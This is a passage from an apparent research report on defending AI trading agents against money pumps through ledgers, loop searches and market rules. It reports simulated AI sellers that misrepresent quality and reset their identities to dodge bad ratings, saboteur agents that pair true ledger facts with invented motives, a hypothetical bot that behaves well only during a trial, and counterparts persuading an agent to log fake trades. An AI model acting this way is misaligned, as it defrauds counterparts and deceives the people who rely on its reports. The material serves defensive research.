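Each entry should state the goods, the price, the counterpart, the copy and the time. Here are five entries from an imaginary ledger.

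| Time | Copy | Counterpart | Gives | Receives | Cash paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | 1 | Account 41 | Cartridge | Nothing | −$10 |
| 10:05 | 2 | Account 58 | Nothing | Cartridge | $12 |
| 10:07 | 3 | Account 41 | A | C | $1 |
| 10:15 | 3 | Account 77 | C | B | $1 |
| 10:21 | 3 | Account 58 | B | A | $1 |

One search can find both kinds of loss. The program treats each good as a point, adds a point for "nothing", and draws an arrow for each trade from what the principal gave to what it received. It then looks for closed loops in which the principal paid more cash than it received. The first loop runs from the cartridge to "nothing" and back, and costs $2. The other runs from A to C to B to A and costs $3.

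The program can find profitable loops without listing every loop. *On the Just-In-Time Discovery of Profit-Generating Transactions in DeFi Protocols* (2021) describes how traders can search cryptocurrency markets for such loops with the standard Bellman–Ford–Moore algorithm. For 20 goods and 1,000 entries, the algorithm needs about 20,000 steps, which a computer finishes almost instantly. If the trades are recorded as exchange rates instead of dollar payments, the program adds the logarithms of the rates. An agent that gets back 98% of the quantity it gave up in each of three swaps ends the loop with about 94% of what it had.

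This search misses trades that bundle goods. When an agent sells two subscriptions together for $101 and buys them back for $59 each, the three entries don't form a loop of single goods. The program can instead look for any group of entries in which the goods cancel out but the cash doesn't. That search can become very slow on a long record, so it suits short periods.

Each copy should run the search before it accepts an offer. The program adds the proposed trade as a trial entry and looks for a costly loop that includes it. In the cartridge example, it would find that the first copy had just sold for $10, and the company could move stock between the copies instead of paying $12. The check and the new entry have to happen in one step, because otherwise two copies could search at the same moment, find nothing and both accept.

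A match doesn't prove that anyone is exploiting the agent. If moving a cartridge between two offices costs $3, the company saves $1 by selling the cartridge at one office for $10 and buying another at the other office for $12. The program should also search only recent trades and treat a used laptop as a different good from a new one. Otherwise, it would flag a company that buys a laptop for $1,000 and sells it three years later for $200. Adding up the cash also avoids false alarms from circular trades like those in CoffeeBench.

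If nothing in the principal's own records explains the match, the program should refuse the trade and stop every copy from trading those goods. If a retest confirms that the copies would repeat the loop, the builder has to repair their valuations.

Exchanges already prevent a simpler version of the problem, in which a trader's own orders match each other. CME Group, which runs futures exchanges, lets traders put a shared identifier on all their orders. If a buy order would match a sell order with the same identifier, the system cancels one or both, even when the orders come through different firms. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 14-28* (2014) requires US brokers to have procedures for preventing a pattern of such self-trades by one algorithm or by related ones. FINRA generally treats self-trades by unrelated algorithms within one firm as genuine. Neither measure would catch the cartridge trades,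 because the two copies trade with a counterpart and not directly with each other.

The program that settles payments should write the ledger entries. If the language model wrote them, a counterpart might persuade one copy of the agent to record a trade that never happened. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (2026) audited the code of AI trading systems and found four that wrote to long-lived memory without checking what they stored. Two loaded that memory from pickle files, a format that can run hidden code when loaded. The paper's remedies include checking entries before storing them and signing the stored records so that any changes can be detected.

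### Money as a record of past trades

Economists have long connected records of trades with money. In *The Technological Role of Fiat Money*, Kocherlakota (1998) imagines that John has apples and wants bananas, while Paul wants apples but has no bananas. Paul pays John for the apples, and John uses the money to buy bananas from George. The money shows George that John has already given something up. If everyone knew the full history of trades, George could give John the bananas because John had given up his apples, and nobody would need the money.

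The record would work like an imaginary balance sheet, on which a person's balance rises when they give goods away and falls when they receive them. *Money is Memory* (1996) proves that people with full knowledge of past trades can achieve any distribution of goods they could achieve with money. The reverse holds only in some economies, so money is a more limited form of memory. *Memory-based mechanisms for economic agents* (2017) finds that software agents could reproduce many kinds of monetary system with very little stored information about each agent, possibly a single bit.

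A principal can't detect a money pump from the agent's bank balance alone. An agent that starts with A and $100 and trades round the cycle once ends up with A and $97, but so does an agent that starts with the same holdings and spends $3 on paper clips. To tell the two apart, the principal needs to know what was traded, which a ledger records.

In a lecture at MIT, *Distributed Ledger as Solution to an Information Problem*, Townsend (2025) explains another use for that information. In an older model by the economists Ostroy and Starr, traders meet in pairs and try to reach an efficient result in a single round. Without money, a large dealer or bank credit, they sometimes can't do this unless they know what people they haven't met have already traded, which a ledger can show. But Townsend points out that the traders in this model share a goal and have no reason to keep secrets. Those assumptions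 are reasonable for copies working for one principal but not for rival companies.

### Private and open ledgers

Only one principal and its copies can read a private ledger, while an open ledger covers a whole market and anyone trading there can read it. The wider coverage helps when a counterpart takes a small sum from each of 100 companies, because each company's record would contain only its own small loss.

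An open ledger could also help identify counterparts that work together. *Detecting and Quantifying Wash Trading on Decentralized Cryptocurrency Exchanges* (2021) looks for groups of traders in which a chain of trades leads from every member to every other. Such groups can arise by coincidence, so the method counts how often the same group appears. This search requires records of the trades that counterparts make with each other, which a private ledger lacks.

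However, exploiters can also read the open ledger and run the same search for loops. In the earlier example of rented computing capacity, a counterpart that spent $500 finding the cycle lost $332 if the company reviewed its trades daily. If the counterpart could read the cycle in a public record for free, it would make $168.

Kocherlakota acknowledges a similar problem. An insurer that knew someone's full history of medical purchases might infer a genetic risk of heart disease and refuse to cover them, whereas the amount of money they hold usually reveals much less. A full record can also expose an agent's preference cycle, which is likewise a lasting private weakness.

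In *When AI Agents Meet MEV*, Ye, Xu and Wu (2026) simulated an attacker who read an agent's last 20 cryptocurrency trades and tried to predict when the next trade would come and which blockchains it would connect. The attacker was always right about an agent that followed fixed rules. When the agent varied its behaviour moderately, the attacker predicted both correctly 54.2% of the time, and the blockchains alone 83.5% of the time. For a money pump, what the agent will trade matters more than when, so random timing would be a weak defence. The simulated agent was a simple program with added noise, and a language model might be harder to predict.

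Current AI negotiators may not make much use of a ledger's information, since the agents that Cosentino and colleagues studied made little use of what they knew about their counterparts. This is only limited reassurance, because searching a ledger for cycles doesn't require a language model.

A ledger can even lose its owner business if other people know about it. Berker and colleagues describe a customer, Alice, who gives an investment bot a free trial before trusting it with her money. If the bot can't remember whether the trial is over, cheating is too risky, because Alice might catch it before she has handed anything over. With perfect memory, it could behave well during the trial and then steal her money. Alice foresees this and doesn't use the bot, which leaves both worse off. *Conditional Recall* (2025) proposes running agents on secure hardware that provably deletes what they learn.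 Two sides could then tell each other their valuations without leaving a record for later negotiations.

An open ledger also needs people to verify its entries. In the model in *Distributed ledgers and the governance of money* (Auer, Monnet and Shin, 2021), these verifiers can take bribes, so the system has to pay them more than their costs. If they care enough about future pay, a single verifier works best. Otherwise it can be better to have many verifiers vote and to limit the size of each trade. Verifiers also have to confirm events outside the ledger, such as whether a delivery arrived. A private ledger avoids most of these problems because the principal can keep it and has a strong incentive to keep it accurate.

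### Counterparts that change their names

After finding a costly loop, a principal may want to block the counterpart, but the counterpart may return under another name. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, May 2026) tested sellers that could do this. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all run by GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds in a simulation repeated five times. A high-quality product cost $4 to make and sold for $8, while a low-quality one cost $2 and sold for $3. A seller could make $6 instead of $4 by selling a low-quality product as a high-quality one. Buyers discovered the true quality after paying and could leave a bad rating, but sellers could later re-enter the market with a clean record.

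Every round, the researchers also questioned each seller outside the game. In one question, they told the seller that it had many bad reviews because of past fraud and asked whether it would reset its identity. Sellers chose to reset in 63.4% of cases. The wording was the same whatever the seller's actual record, so the figure doesn't mean that 63% of sellers had cheated and were planning to escape. In the game itself, sellers re-entered 10.6 times per run, or about once each.

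Bad ratings also didn't reduce these sellers' sales, because the buyers had enough money to buy everything on offer and did. The study is good evidence that GPT-4o will drop a damaged identity, but it can't show how often current models would do so when a clean record increases sales.

When counterparts change their names, blocking them by name fails, but the search for loops still works because it tracks the goods and the principal's own copies.

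Lei and colleagues also tested a safeguard that doesn't depend on a seller's past. Sellers could back a claim of high quality with an $8 deposit. A buyer who received low quality could pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the deposit, leaving the seller with a $2 loss. At these prices, cheating on a backed claim pays less than honesty if buyers challenge more than a quarter of false claims. With deposits available, sales of falsely described products fell from 45.8 to 14.0 per run. When the researchers told sellers about a price war, deposits made little difference (8.0 false sales with them and 9.8 without). Deposits also wouldn't stop a money pump, since the counterpart makes no false claim for the agent to challenge.

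### True entries and false stories

In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (July 2026), Ng and Shen tested several ways of protecting honest traders. Eighteen agents running on DeepSeek-V3 bartered three goods for 200 rounds. Each agent could make one of the goods, losing 1 point per unit, and earned 3 points for each unit it consumed of the other two. An agent could also accept a trade, take the goods and deliver nothing. The researchers added simple programs that always did this: four after round 50, four more after round 100 and eight more after round 150.

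They ran the market once under each of eight sets of rules. The scores are the average honest agent's points over the whole run.

| Added rule | How it works | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | A neutral program carries out the trade if both sides ask it to | 1,556 |
| Network rewiring | Agents can drop trading partners and request new ones | 1,352 |
| Governance | A program warns, fines and suspends cheats | 1,288 |
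| None | Agents can only send messages | 1,209 |
| Contracting | Agents can sign contracts with a 6-point penalty for breach | 1,130 |
| Global reputation | Everyone can read a score calculated from each agent's past trades | 1,105 |
| Complaints | For a 1-point fee, an adjudicator checks a complaint against the public ledger | 852 |
| Costly sanctions | Agents can pay to punish others | 685 |

The reputation scores and the complaints both relied on records of past trades, and both did worse than adding no rule, possibly because agents already had their own history with each partner under every set of rules. The filing fee and the fine for an invalid complaint also discouraged agents from complaining.

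Mediation did better than contracting because it made cheating impossible and was easy to use. It was free, and agents used it for 57.8% of their trades. Contracts required several steps, and agents completed only 2,717 trades with them, compared with 12,563 when no rule was added. They also broke 708 of the 3,330 contracts that came due.

Ng and Shen then added saboteurs, run by the same language model, to the market that had mediation. Generic lies did little harm, because honest agents trusted the public ledger over claims they couldn't verify. In the most damaging attack, the saboteurs cited a real trade from the ledger and added a motive that nobody could check, for example that a partner was saving its best rates for someone else. They sent 1,099 of these messages, along with 766 attractive trade proposals they never meant to honour.

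The honest agents' score fell by 13.3%, from 1,556 to 1,350, and they made 28.5% fewer trades with each other in rounds 51 to 100. The 13.3% drop is weak evidence of how much damage the attack does, because each version was run only once and the first version of the attack raised the score by 14.0%. Ng and Shen think that version backfired by giving honest agents more chances to trade, but chance could also cause a swing that large.

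A seller could easily try this tactic on a trading agent by truthfully pointing out that the company paid $12 for a cartridge on Tuesday, then adding that supplies are running out. The copy can check the price in the ledger, but it should treat the statement about supplies like any other unsupported claim from a seller.

### Testing a ledger before relying on it

Apparently no one has published a test in which copies of an AI agent share a ledger while a counterpart tries to run a money pump on them. The theorems about money and memory concern idealised traders, and the simulations by Lei and colleagues and by Ng and Shen tested defences against cheating. Exchanges use shared identifiers on live orders, and researchers have developed loop searches for cryptocurrency markets, but combining the two to protect an AI agent from its own inconsistencies is still a proposal.

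An auditor can test the ledger with the scripted counterpart. The script opens conversations with two copies under different account names, asks each for its buying and selling prices, and trades between them whenever one will pay more than the other charges. Running the script 50 times with the ledger and 50 times without it measures how much money the ledger saves. Some runs should start both trades at the same moment to test whether both can still pass the check.

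The auditor should also include trades that look like loops but serve the principal, such as rebooking the original flight after a meeting returns to its original day. A ledger that blocks too many of these could cost the principal more than the money pump would.

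## Using market rules to limit exploitation

Suppose you believe eating an apple will save your life, so you would pay $10 million for one. In an ordinary market, this mistake costs you nothing because everyone pays the same price for apples. But if you believe only one farmer's apples will save you, and the farmer knows it, you could lose a fortune. Laibson (2018) uses this example in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium* to show that competition can protect people from their own mistakes. Likewise, an agent with inconsistent preferences may lose money in some markets but not in others.

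### Why a lap can cost nothing

Suppose A costs $50, B costs $51 and C costs $53 in a market where many traders buy and sell all three at those prices. The agent whose preferences cycle through A, B and C pays $3 to swap A for C, then gets back $2 when it swaps C for B and $1 when it swaps B for A, so the full cycle costs it nothing. It would have paid more for each swap, but any trader who asked for more would have lost the sale to another. The market prices act as the single set of dollar values that makes the payments around every cycle sum to zero.

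In *Safety in Markets*, Laibson and Yariv (2007) proved a related theorem about agents whose preferences change over time. In a competitive economy, where all traders take market prices as given and those prices balance supply and demand, no such agent makes a series of trades that leaves it with strictly less than it started with. This holds even if the agents are wrong about how they will behave later.

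Laibson illustrates this with an idealised agent that owns 3 units of a good for day 1, 2 units for day 2 and 1 unit for day 3. The agent always gives the current day twice the weight of any later day. On day 1 it ranks plans by

ln c₁ + ½(ln c₂ + ln c₃),

where c₁ is the amount it consumes on day 1, and so on. On day 2 it ranks what is left by ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃. It doesn't foresee this change, and expects to go on treating days 2 and 3 equally.

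| Units for days 1, 2 and 3 | One trader makes all the offers | Traders compete |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After the trade on day 1 | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After the trade on day 2 | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

A sole trader can charge the agent for splitting days 2 and 3 evenly, then charge it again for undoing the split. The agent ends up with less on every day, and the trader gains about a third of a unit. When traders compete, the agent can exchange units one for one between any two days. It moves half a unit from day 2 to day 3, changes its mind, and moves it back without losing anything.

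An agent that foresaw its change of mind would keep its 3, 2 and 1 units even when facing the sole trader. Either lookahead or competition between traders can therefore protect the agent in this example.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem doesn't cover preference cycles, in which an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A on the same day. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* (Selden and Wei, 2015) states the theorem's assumptions. The agent knows current and future prices, which stay fixed. Its preferences are time-separable, meaning that it values a plan by adding up a separate number for each date. More is always better at each date, with diminishing returns. An agent that assigns numbers this way can't have a preference cycle, though its preferences can conflict from one day to the next.

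If prices stay fixed and trading costs nothing, an agent with cyclic preferences can still trade around its cycle without losing money. But the agent could prevent the market from settling. If A, B and C all cost the same, it always prefers another good to the one it holds, so it has no fixed demand that prices could balance with supply. Preferences that change over time can cause a similar problem. Gabrieli and Ghosal found that when agents with such preferences correctly foresee prices, there may be no prices that balance supply and demand.

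Laibson and Yariv give a counterexample in which preferences aren't time-separable. On day 1, the agent cares only about how much it will consume on day 3. On day 2, it will spend any extra money on that day's consumption, and the more it consumes that day, the less it will want for day 3. For example, if day-2 goods are $2.50 a unit and day-3 goods are $1, the agent might buy two units for day 3 if it had $2 left, but only 1.4 if it had $4.50. If it has $4.50 on day 1, it would therefore rather throw away $2.50 than keep it. Real purchases are often linked across dates. For example, a company that rents plenty of computing capacity this week may need less next week.

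According to Yariv and Laibson (2004), an earlier version of *Safety in Markets*, such losses are plausible when trading is costly only if agents wrongly predict their own behaviour. The agent that moved half a unit to day 3 and back would pay two fees and end up where it began. If it had foreseen the second trade, it would have skipped both. An AI agent whose answers change with the wording of an offer could easily fail to foresee its own later trades.

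Competition also doesn't prevent trades that the agent will regret. Laibson gives an example in which the agent starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units and ends with 3, 2 and 1. Its holdings keep their market value, but it is worse off by its preferences on each of the three days than if it had never traded.

### Private negotiations

When an agent bargains privately with only one counterpart, the counterpart can charge almost as much as the agent would pay for each swap. If a rival offers the same swaps, each can win the agent's business by charging a little less, so prices fall towards the real differences in value between the goods.

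An agent needs rival quotes for the same swap, and it has to choose between them by price. Having several counterparts doesn't help if each is the only one offering a particular swap. In Microsoft Research's simulated market, agents tended to favour the fastest reply, which would let a seller win without lowering its price. Collecting quotes takes a consistent agent some time, and the agent occasionally misses a good deal that expires before the other quotes arrive.

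An agent's record of avoiding exploitation in a competitive market is not good evidence that it would be safe in a private negotiation. Nau and McCardle (1991), in *Arbitrage, Rationality, and Equilibrium*, treat the absence of riskless profits as a property of the whole market, and argue that individuals look rational because they have adapted to the market. An agent might have avoided exploitation because other traders kept prices consistent.

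### Losses that competition doesn't remove

A market can itself be the means of exploitation. *Money Pumps in the Market* (Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2008) studies agents that look at someone who has already bought a lottery and buy it too if that person did well. It shows that such agents can be exploited through market speculation in an asset with no intrinsic value.

In a simplified example, suppose a worthless token costs $1 or $3 each day with equal probability, and buyers resell it the next day. An agent that copies successful buyers will buy only after the price has risen from $1 to $3. It always pays $3 and resells for $2 on average, so it loses an average of $1 per purchase. A trader who sells the agent the token and buys it back the next day gains an average of $1 per sale.

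Everyone in this market pays the same price on the same day, so a rule against charging the agent more than others wouldn't help. The example is consistent with Laibson and Yariv's theorem, which assumes that agents know future prices. A builder can avoid the loss by having the agent value an asset based on what it will pay out or what the principal will use it for. Public trade records could make the problem worse by giving the agent more winners to copy.

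Hidden fees can also survive competition. In a model Laibson developed with Xavier Gabaix, some customers don't think about add-on fees when they choose a product. Suppose a bank account costs $100 a year to run, and half the customers will pay $60 in fees they didn't foresee. Competing banks will charge $70 for the account and break even. Customers who overlook the fees pay $130, while the others pay $70 and go to $10 worth of trouble to avoid the fees. A bank that charged $100 with no hidden fees would attract neither group.

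A marketplace could require sellers to show the total price first. In 76 online auctions of iPods, a $1 increase in the shipping charge raised the seller's revenue by $1.13 when the charge appeared only at checkout, but by $0.66 when it appeared at the top of the page. The bidders were people, so the effects may differ in size for AI agents. The rule would raise the price for careful customers, who in the bank example would lose their subsidy and pay $100 instead of $80.

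### Simulated traders that attack the agent's prices

A builder can also set up a market inside the agent, where simulated traders try to exploit its prices. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses such a market to assign probabilities to mathematical statements. The agent's probability for a statement is the price at which it will buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true.

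Suppose the agent prices a statement at $0.50 and its double negation at $0.60, although one is true exactly when the other is. A simulated trader buys a tenth of a ticket on the statement and sells a tenth of a ticket on the double negation. It makes one cent whether the statement is true or false. If the agent never closed the gap, the trader could make a cent every day forever.

Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings in every outcome that is logically possible given what has been proved so far. A trader exploits the agent if, over all days and all those outcomes, its losses never exceed some fixed amount while its gains have no upper limit. A trader is efficient if the time it needs to work out its strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The agent's prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits the agent.

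The algorithm considers more traders over time and gives each a budget to limit its losses. Every day, it combines their orders and looks for prices at which the combined orders can gain almost nothing. Such prices exist because the traders must adjust their orders smoothly. If a trader would buy a ticket at $0.40 and sell it at $0.60, there is a price in between at which it does neither. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the resulting prices meet the criterion and that the agent's probabilities become consistent in the limit.

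The method concerns beliefs, because a ticket's value depends on whether a statement is true. Whether the principal should prefer A to C can't be settled by proof in the same way. The researchers also call the algorithm "ultimately impractical". It uses computing resources inefficiently, and its guarantees apply only in the long run. A trader could still make a large finite profit, possibly more than the principal has.

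A builder could try a much smaller version. Every night, a set of programs would search the agent's stored prices for profitable swaps, bundles and bets, and the builder would correct the prices that made these trades possible. This would protect the agent only from the kinds of attack the programs try. For an agent that is already consistent, the main drawback would be the computing time.

### Posted prices, waiting periods and limits on swaps

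A marketplace can give an agent some of the protection of competition, even with only one seller, by requiring posted prices. The seller would have to set one price for each good, offer it to everyone, and accept trade-ins at the same price. It would also have to keep its prices fixed for some minimum time, such as a day, because otherwise it could raise the price of each good just before the agent wanted it.

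The rule prevents haggling, so consistent agents can miss out on a deal. If a seller's cost is $40 and its posted price is $50, a buyer that values the good at $45 will leave, although both would have gained from a sale at $42.

Other rules limit how often an agent can trade, or make trading more expensive. In the earlier example of rented computing capacity, a counterpart spent $500 finding a cycle, then charged $40, $30 and $20 for the three swaps. It completed the cycle twice a day until the company's weekly review. The table compares three rules, assuming that the contracts have equal market prices.

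| Rule | Cash the company pays the counterpart in a week | Counterpart's profit |
|---|---|---|
| No new rule | $1,260 | $676 |
| The company's agent can make only one swap a day | $220 | −$294 |
| The counterpart pays the marketplace $20 per swap instead of $2 | $1,260 | −$80 |
| The agent can't return within a week to a contract it gave up if it has less money than before | $70 | −$434 |

These figures are only calculations, and there seems to be no published test of such rules with AI agents and a real money pump. The rules also might not deter a counterpart that exploits many companies at once. Even with the limit on returning to an old contract, it could collect $7,000 from 100 companies at a cost of $900.

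A wait between swaps gives the principal time to notice a loss. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Virtual Agent Economies* that people often can't supervise AI agents in real time, because the agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant. The wait harms a consistent agent that has a good reason to swap twice in a day, for example if the data centre it has just moved to breaks down.

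A right to cancel is another kind of cooling-off period. It helps only if the principal or a separate program uses it, because an agent with a preference cycle prefers what it got in each swap to what it gave up, so it wouldn't cancel. Sellers would probably raise their prices for everyone, since buyers could cancel whenever the market price fell.

Raising fees enough to stop exploitation can also block sensible trades. If the counterpart charged the most the agent would pay, $120 a lap, it would still make a profit after the $20 fee. The fee would have to reach $40 a swap to make every lap unprofitable, and it would then also prevent any sensible swap in which the two sides together gain less than $40. In a competitive market with posted prices, where a lap would otherwise cost the agent nothing, a fee can itself cause the agent to lose money.

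Limiting an agent's ability to get back goods it has given up protects it even if several counterparts exploit it at once or change their names. The protection applies only on the marketplace that enforces the limit. The limit would also hinder dealers, who buy and sell the same goods all day and may need to buy at $51 what they sold at $50. If dealers left, other traders would have less competition to protect them.

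A marketplace may have little reason to adopt a rule that reduces trading. At $2 a swap, it earns $84 a week from the laps in this example. Laibson describes a similar problem in what he calls the curse of education, where firms don't correct customers' mistakes because better-informed customers would be less profitable.

### Auctions with equal budgets

In an auction, rival bids set the price, so a seller can't simply charge the most one agent would pay. Tomašev and colleagues propose using auctions to share out resources that many users' agents want, such as computing power or access to data. In their proposal, which builds on a thought experiment by the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, every user gets the same amount of a special currency, and their agents bid with it. The result should pass the envy test, meaning no user would rather have another user's purchases and leftover currency than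 their own.

Equal budgets limit what an agent can lose if it can't buy more of the currency with real money. But preference cycles can make the envy test impossible to pass. Suppose three agents all have the A, B, C cycle and would pay at least one coin for any swap they prefer, and each receives one of the goods. To avoid envy, the agent with A needs at least one more coin than the agent with C, the agent with C needs at least one more than the agent with B, and the agent with B needs at least one more than the agent with A. No division of the coins can meet all three conditions.

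The proposal also has problems when every agent is consistent. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that more capable agents may bid better even with equal budgets, and that people without agents could be left out. Fair allocations can also create less total value than other allocations. *Agent Exchange* (2025) proposes a more commercial platform, modelled on auctions for online advertising space, where teams of agents would bid for tasks. Neither proposal provides evidence that auctions protect inconsistent agents.

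### What traders should see

A marketplace can also choose what to reveal about traders. Hiding an agent's exact limits makes it harder for a counterpart to charge just under them, but the agent may miss good trades if it knows too little about the other side. *InfoBid* (2025) introduced a simulation for studying this choice in auctions and found that AI bidders behaved in line with auction theory.

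*Who Should Know What?* tested ten models in double auctions, where both buyers and sellers name prices. Three buyers and three sellers each traded at most one unit and submitted their prices simultaneously. The auction matched the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. Each pair traded at the midpoint of their two prices, until a bid was lower than the asking price and the auction stopped. Buyers couldn't bid more than the good was worth to them, and sellers couldn't ask for less than their costs.

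The researchers ran 30 of these markets for each model and level of information. In one version, the agents saw the ranking of buyers by value and sellers by cost. In another, they also saw everyone's exact values and costs. The table gives results for five of the models, as a share of the largest possible total gain.

| Model | Gains when agents saw rankings | Gains when agents also saw exact values |
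|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

Exact information reduced the gains for nine of the ten models, all except Gemini 3.7 Flash. The agents still submitted prices that put the right buyers and sellers together, but they bargained too hard. For example, a buyer who values a good at $80 might offer $65 and a seller whose cost is $30 might ask for $45 when they know only the rankings, and they trade at $55. If each knows how much the other could concede, the buyer might offer $40 and the seller might ask for $70, so they lose a deal worth $50 between them.

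When different models traded with each other, all six combinations tested also did worse with exact information, by 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points. In a separate test with four models, giving exact information only to buyers reduced the sellers' share of the gains, and giving it only to sellers increased that share. A marketplace that reveals one side's limits can therefore shift money to the other side even if nobody's preferences are inconsistent.

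These losses came from failed deals, and the experiment didn't test money pumps. The auctions were also small, and the models used low reasoning effort. But the results are a good reason for a marketplace not to publish agents' exact limits by default.

Keeping limits secret can reduce agents' gains when trades are complicated. In another part of the study, pairs of agents traded several kinds of resources. With ten kinds, exact information helped nine of the ten models and made almost no difference to GPT-6 Sol. GPT-5.1's gains rose from 63.8% to 80.4% of the maximum because it could find better combinations to trade.

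A mediator can use exact information without showing it to the other side. The researchers had a third copy of the model propose a trade that would maximise the total gain, and the trade took place only if both agents privately accepted it. The four models tested as mediators came close to the maximum when given exact values, but direct negotiation did better when they were given only rankings. To use such a mediator, even a consistent agent would have to reveal its limits to the marketplace and trust it not to pass them on.
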